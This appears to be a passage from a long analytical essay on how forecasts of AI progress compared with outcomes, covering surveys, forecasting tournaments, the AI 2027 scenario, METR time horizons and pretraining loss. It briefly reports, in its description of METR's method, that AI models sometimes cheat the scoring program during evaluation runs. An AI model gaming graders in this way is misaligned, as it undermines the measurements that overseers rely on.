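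A footnote in the institute's own summary defines the AGI date as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in the world is much harder than beating nine professionals out of ten, so a reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast a more capable system than it did.

### Whether researchers have a date to report

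Some critics say that surveys like these credit researchers with knowledge they lack, since building AI gives little practice at forecasting it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* called the 2023 survey speculative and suggested that it might be biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues partly agree, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should take the answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

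Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. People often used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about catastrophe, and a survey can refute that even if every respondent is a poor forecaster. Governments also have to decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, and either decision rests on a guess about the future. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

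The first reason is sound, but it concerns what researchers believe, not when AI will arrive. The second is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore the surveys in favor of a hunch. It supports preparing for a wide range of dates but gives little support to 2047 in particular, since the same researchers' colleagues said 2116 when the question mentioned occupations. Grace herself says individual predictions differ so much that most must be quite inaccurate, though the group as a whole might still do well.

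Adamczewski suggests that expert opinion on AI timelines may be "undefined or unstable". Many respondents may have had no date in mind until the survey asked for one, and then built an answer from whatever the wording suggested. They also seem unaware of how much they disagree with each other. When the 2023 survey asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

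## How scored forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but enough forecasts of test scores, company revenues and mathematical results have resolved since 2022 to show a pattern. AI usually did better on tests than forecasters expected, and far better in mathematics. Some forecasts of its effects outside the tests were too high, some were too low, and some were right.

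### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prize money on the forecasting site Hypermind for predictions of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. One of the others tests whether AI can recognise actions in videos, and the other tests whether it can recognise objects in images altered to mislead it.

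| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. AI did worse than forecast only on the altered images, which test its reliability more than its ability. The size of the MATH error was partly a coincidence, because Google published the record-breaking model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

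The result surprised Steinhardt as well, and in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, both well within what he had expected. The pooled Metaculus forecast did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again, although Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median was too low because combining two existing models would already beat it. One participant blamed the site's design, which limited how uncertain a forecast could be and displayed the current score, perhaps encouraging people to forecast close to it.

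That participant had stayed out of some MMLU forecasting after learning GPT-4's score months before it was public. Company insiders may therefore know the answer to a question that others are still forecasting. A question's rules can matter just as much. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, but the rules did not allow calculators.

Steinhardt's improvement is what one would expect from the research on expertise, since he had a clear result to learn from within a year. But the improvement was on only two questions, and he admitted he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data.

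### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and try to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to results that AI later achieved, as listed in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

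| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

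The same general improvement in language models raised all four results, so the four surprises are not separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes if they were independent, but the chance could have been as high as 2.3% if they were closely linked.

The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about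 AI and less accurate about climate. Their better record on AI might therefore reflect enthusiasm for their own field as much as knowledge of it.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This comparison makes the forecasters look worse than they were, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. If twenty independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives each one 5% has the odds exactly right. But there is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case a rule of always predicting 0% gets a perfect score and beats the forecaster. A no-change rule would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, because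 it would have predicted that scores would stay at their 2022 level.

The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. It did not beat trend extrapolation. This gives some support to trusting measured trends over judgement, though most of the 38 questions were not about AI.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither those who feared such catastrophes nor those who dismissed them had a clearly better record. But participants differed little in accuracy and there were few questions, so a real link might have been hard to detect. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom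 will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters can do well over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers recruited mainly among followers of AI Digest, a publication that explains AI, and half the respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

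| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

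These forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The respondents had some advantages over the tournament's participants. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and most already expected fast progress. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after that had much less left to predict.

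Respondents did worse on questions about the world outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

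The survey also allows a more direct test of timelines than the tournament did. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason timelines and accuracy weren't clearly linked is that someone who thinks benchmark scores capture little of what AGI requires can expect them to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away.

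### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which has made forecasts since mid-2025, has underestimated AI on the benchmarks that can already be checked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel gave even odds that AI would reach 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Several months before Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, respondents to the AI Digest survey had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so a better forecast was available at the time.

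In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. GPT-5.2 therefore reached the 2030 forecast by solving three more problems than the experts had expected for 2026. The same reader noted that the leading models had each solved one problem but had together solved three. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the percentages make the error look more precise than it was.

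The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, began to look too low even sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A single new model accounts for the jump, so it doesn't mean that AI's abilities doubled in 18 days. Still, the experts' forecast left almost no room for further progress that year. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which in October he considered on track.

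Superforecasters on the panel also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which he says is the only one of his forecasts that might have been too optimistic.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little visible effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, scores that as correct. The sceptics were right, but this was easier to predict than it looks, because economies usually change slowly and anyone who assumed no change would also have been right. Still, forecasters could be badly wrong about what AI can do and right about its effect on the economy. Narrower measures moved faster than expected. Most people on the panel expected AI to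 assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

Todd's scoring has limits, because he is grading his own forecasts and chose which comparisons to present. He had also argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The institute itself reported the panel's misses on time horizon and programming, so those don't depend on his account.

### The AI 2027 scenario

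*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made the opposite error. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its many numerical predictions with events. For each one, they estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario, where 100% means it kept up and 50% means it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70 to 90%.

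At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development that the authors placed 24 months after the start, in April 2027, would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028. At 75%, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. These dates assume that the pace stays constant, which the authors doubted because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The single percentage hides large differences between forecasts. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, companies reached valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, while OpenAI got there in October. By September 2026, the revenue forecast was clearly too low. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company at $38 billion, and Anthropic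 was at around $65 billion.

The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions and then averaged the groups, which gave 58 to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse measure. For time horizons, the grade also depends on which forecast is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their model.

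People who grade their own forecasts tend to be generous, as Kurzweil was. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering average and published their spreadsheet, but the story's descriptions are easier to grade generously. They had written that coding AIs would take instructions through workplace chat programs. They found little sign of such use but still judged the prediction correct in spirit.

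Progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace doesn't show that its authors were overconfident, because the scenario followed the course they thought most likely, and their median forecast was slower. The scenario was still closer to what happened than most forecasts from people who expected much slower progress.

### Company leaders

Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly so. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

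Some individual predictions failed outright. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, lists three by company leaders with a deadline of 2025, and grades all three as misses:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

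The prediction that AI would be smarter than every human at everything by the end of 2025 clearly failed. Altman's prediction is harder to grade because it doesn't specify how many agents must do how much work. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that agents for everyday errands struggled to find users in 2025, but that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September.

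The website also records an older failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still has too few. Hinton based a claim about which workers hospitals would need on a claim about what AI could do, but hospitals' needs depend on much more than AI's abilities.

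By September 2026 the website had settled only five of its eleven predictions, and four of those were wrong. The correct one came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The list is weak evidence of how often leaders are right, because it collects the most prominent predictions, and those with early deadlines settle first.

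Todd's factor of one to three comes from short-range claims. If it also held for AGI, a leader's "two years" would mean two to six years, but the record includes no test of that.

### Mathematics

Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was solving the Riemann hypothesis. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each. Only one of the seven had been solved before 2026.

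Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic about AI would be when it started solving these problems. Few people expected this to happen soon. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (August 2025) called the resolution of major conjectures by AI "a distant prospect". Forecasters who gave numbers were also wrong by a wide margin.

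| Forecasters | Forecast for AI and a Millennium problem |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 for a problem of this kind |
| 17 Metaculus users, question opened October 2024 | Median of December 2035, with 26.5% before 2030 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

The panel and Metaculus asked different questions. The panel's 60% comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) and its 20% from Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and both forecasts count AI that substantially helps people solve a problem. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so the question will resolve later than the AI solves the problem.

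The first sign that these forecasts might be wrong came in the spring of 2026, when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs in a set of points can be the same distance apart. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended publishing the result in one of the field's best journals without hesitation, and bet that AI's progress in mathematics would not level off soon. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines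 of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a result like this to take about thirty years, but it took 21 months. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

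Todd says his own forecast was 7% because he did not expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly and thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. Others on the panel reasoned the same way. Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on the prize problems.

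The form of the question may also have misled people, because AI needed to solve only one of the six open problems. If each had an independent 5% chance of being solved by some date, the chance of at least one being solved by then would be 26%. A forecaster who considered a single problem and judged it nearly hopeless would have given a probability that was much too low.

Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict when the proof would come. But a discovery that nobody can predict may come early as easily as late, and forecasters who thought AI required a new insight mostly predicted that it was decades away. They should have spread their estimates over a wide range of dates, with more probability on the next few years than most people gave.

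AI may also have turned some problems that required insight into problems of "grind", Armstrong and Sotala's word for progress that takes mainly work and money. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says the Navier–Stokes effort used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. If large searches can find ideas that people used to wait for, then trends in computing and spending give some indication of when hard problems will be solved.

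Epoch AI keeps a list of 49 open problems, each rated by how important a solution would be. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), AI had solved five of them alone and five with human help by the autumn of 2026. Those ten included 8 of the 40 problems in the two lower categories (20%) and 2 of the 9 in the two higher ones (22%). With such small numbers the true rates could differ, but so far the ratings would not have helped anyone guess which problems AI would solve. This is consistent with the argument in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. The paper also argued that progress over longer periods is often regular, but that did not help the survey's respondents in 2024, who misjudged the overall rate of progress too.

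### What the errors have in common

Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks and mathematics. The exceptions include the altered images in Steinhardt's contest and SWE-bench Verified, on which both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* overestimated progress. Forecasts of other measures erred less consistently in one direction. Forecasters underestimated revenue, overestimated public concern and correctly expected little change in the wider economy. An analyst at Open Philanthropy who reviewed earlier forecasts found a similar split. Those forecasts underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other indicators, such as computing power and measures of research output. The analyst doubted that some of those indicators had much to do with AI progress.

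Errors varied with how far ahead people looked and who they were. When forecasting a year ahead, people who followed AI closely were often within about ten percentage points of the result, while a typical AI researcher was off by decades about AI's progress in mathematics. The largest errors also concerned abilities that AI had barely begun to show, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

The choice of questions exaggerates the pattern. Researchers build new benchmarks to be hard for current AI, so forecasters usually start from a score near zero. When FrontierMath stood at 2%, a forecast of 10% could be at most 10 points too high but as much as 90 points too low. Companies then work to raise the scores that people watch. A contest about tests that AI had already nearly mastered, or about robots doing housework, might have produced fewer surprises, or forecasts that were too high. But the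 organisers committed to their questions before knowing the answers, so they can't have picked the surprises afterwards.

Making every forecast faster to correct for all this would be risky. Some forecasters have already adjusted, as Steinhardt did in 2022 and Todd by the end of 2025. On the expert panel, superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, about twice the experts' change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. An adjustment can also go too far. Some AI Digest respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the maximum in 2025 because benchmark scores usually do so quickly once they start to climb, but the best score was seven points below their median forecast.

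## How AI progress is measured, and what the measurements leave out

People also misjudge how AI has just affected their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each of the 246 tasks, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

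The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut, although they could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast.

The developers had recorded the times themselves, so they had the data that contradicted their impression. But they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The difference shows up only in averages over many randomly assigned tasks. So even people judging their own recent work did not meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick, clear feedback.

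The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them very well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could still be useful elsewhere and that later models might speed up these developers. In a post on how it presents its research, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

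METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

These figures probably understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people running several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR considers the new results a likely lower bound on the speedup and only very weak evidence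 of its size. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

The remaining evidence is self-reports, which the first trial gave good reason to distrust. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who had the trial's results in mind, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in the first trial. These findings could both be true, because the survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, value and speed.

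### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement doesn't depend on anyone's impression of AI. It compares AI with people who do the same tasks separately:

1. METR chooses tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR averages the successful times, using the geometric mean.
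3. An AI attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.
6. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

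The curve in step 4 uses log-odds. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time, p is the AI's chance of success, α reflects its general ability, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. Solving for the length at which the chance of success is q gives

t = 2^((α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β)

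At 50% the inner logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 3.54 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is one hour. The AI succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes, 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Someone could correctly say this AI has a horizon of an hour or of 12 minutes, depending on the success rate they choose.

The doubling time between two models is the time between their releases divided by the number of times the horizon doubled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

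According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The human times come from people new to the code, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

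### How firm the values are

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% horizons under both versions of the set, shown here in minutes with their confidence intervals.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
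| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, though the models hadn't changed. Because the estimate for the older model fell and those for newer models rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty and so give a slightly different trend. In March 2026, it corrected a calculation error, which changed the estimates again.

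The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the revision does. METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019, which multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year. It is 131 days since 2023 (6.9 times a year) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17 times a year). The most recent figure may show that progress has sped up, but it is based on fewer models, so chance affects the slope more.

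METR has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the set had only 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. With so few failures, the data give little information about the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

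The human completion times are also least reliable for the long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1 had a measured time, and METR estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of all 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The time horizons of the best models therefore depend partly on people's estimates of how long work takes.

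Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data without assuming that AI's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, they found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Roughly three of the doublings since GPT-4 fell within this easier range. Their model also predicted success more accurately than the standard curve on tasks left out of the fitting. They accept that measured horizons have grown exponentially but dispute that every doubling represents the same gain in ability.

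At the other end of the scale, task length may stop being meaningful. Cotra points out that a team can split a month-long software project into pieces, though it can't usefully do the same with an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. Even so, a horizon of a year might not be much harder to reach than one of a few weeks.

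METR released a new set of measurements in November 2026 that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. AI was still improving exponentially on some of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

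### Pretraining loss

A different measure needs no tasks and no human times. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next fragment of a huge body of text. Later training teaches them to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes tracking how well models predict after the first stage alone. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N fragments that really came next, its loss is

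L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better for both.

OpenAI calculates the loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training, so a model is much less likely to have already seen the test. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the right fragment a probability of 37% on average (the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

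*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier pace, but takes less than one at the later pace.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the steep line may reflect OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model released around the time of the bend as the result of two years of research coming together at once. If gw is right, ordinary human research went unused for a while and then produced gains within months, so the steep line is weak evidence about the years ahead. gw doesn't claim to know that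 this happened, but considers it the default explanation. It should remain the default until OpenAI publishes more data, because the steep line covers less than a year of releases from one company.

The graph may also contain measurement errors. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it cuts text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the change can raise the loss without making a model worse, and it isn't clear that OpenAI's figures allow for this. The sample of code used for testing is also small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts that it is.

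A bigger problem is that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Meanwhile, the models' time horizon went from minutes to hours, so anyone watching only loss would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stalled.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss an excellent research tool, and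 he published Anthropic's own curve in reply to Pachocki. But each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the two scales. Kaplan was also answering Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. He expects that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that loss would then leave out even more of the progress.

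Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress isn't reflected in perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress didn't show up as lower perplexity. Ivanov isn't sure that the leading companies' unreleased models follow the same pattern.

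Loss is also hard to translate into abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. A forecaster can extend the trend in loss to that range, but has to guess what a model at that loss could do.

### What the tests leave out

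Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, because thousands of runs are too many for people to mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so companies can train AI most effectively on the kinds of work that are easiest to test. Scores may then rise faster than general ability, even if nobody cheats.

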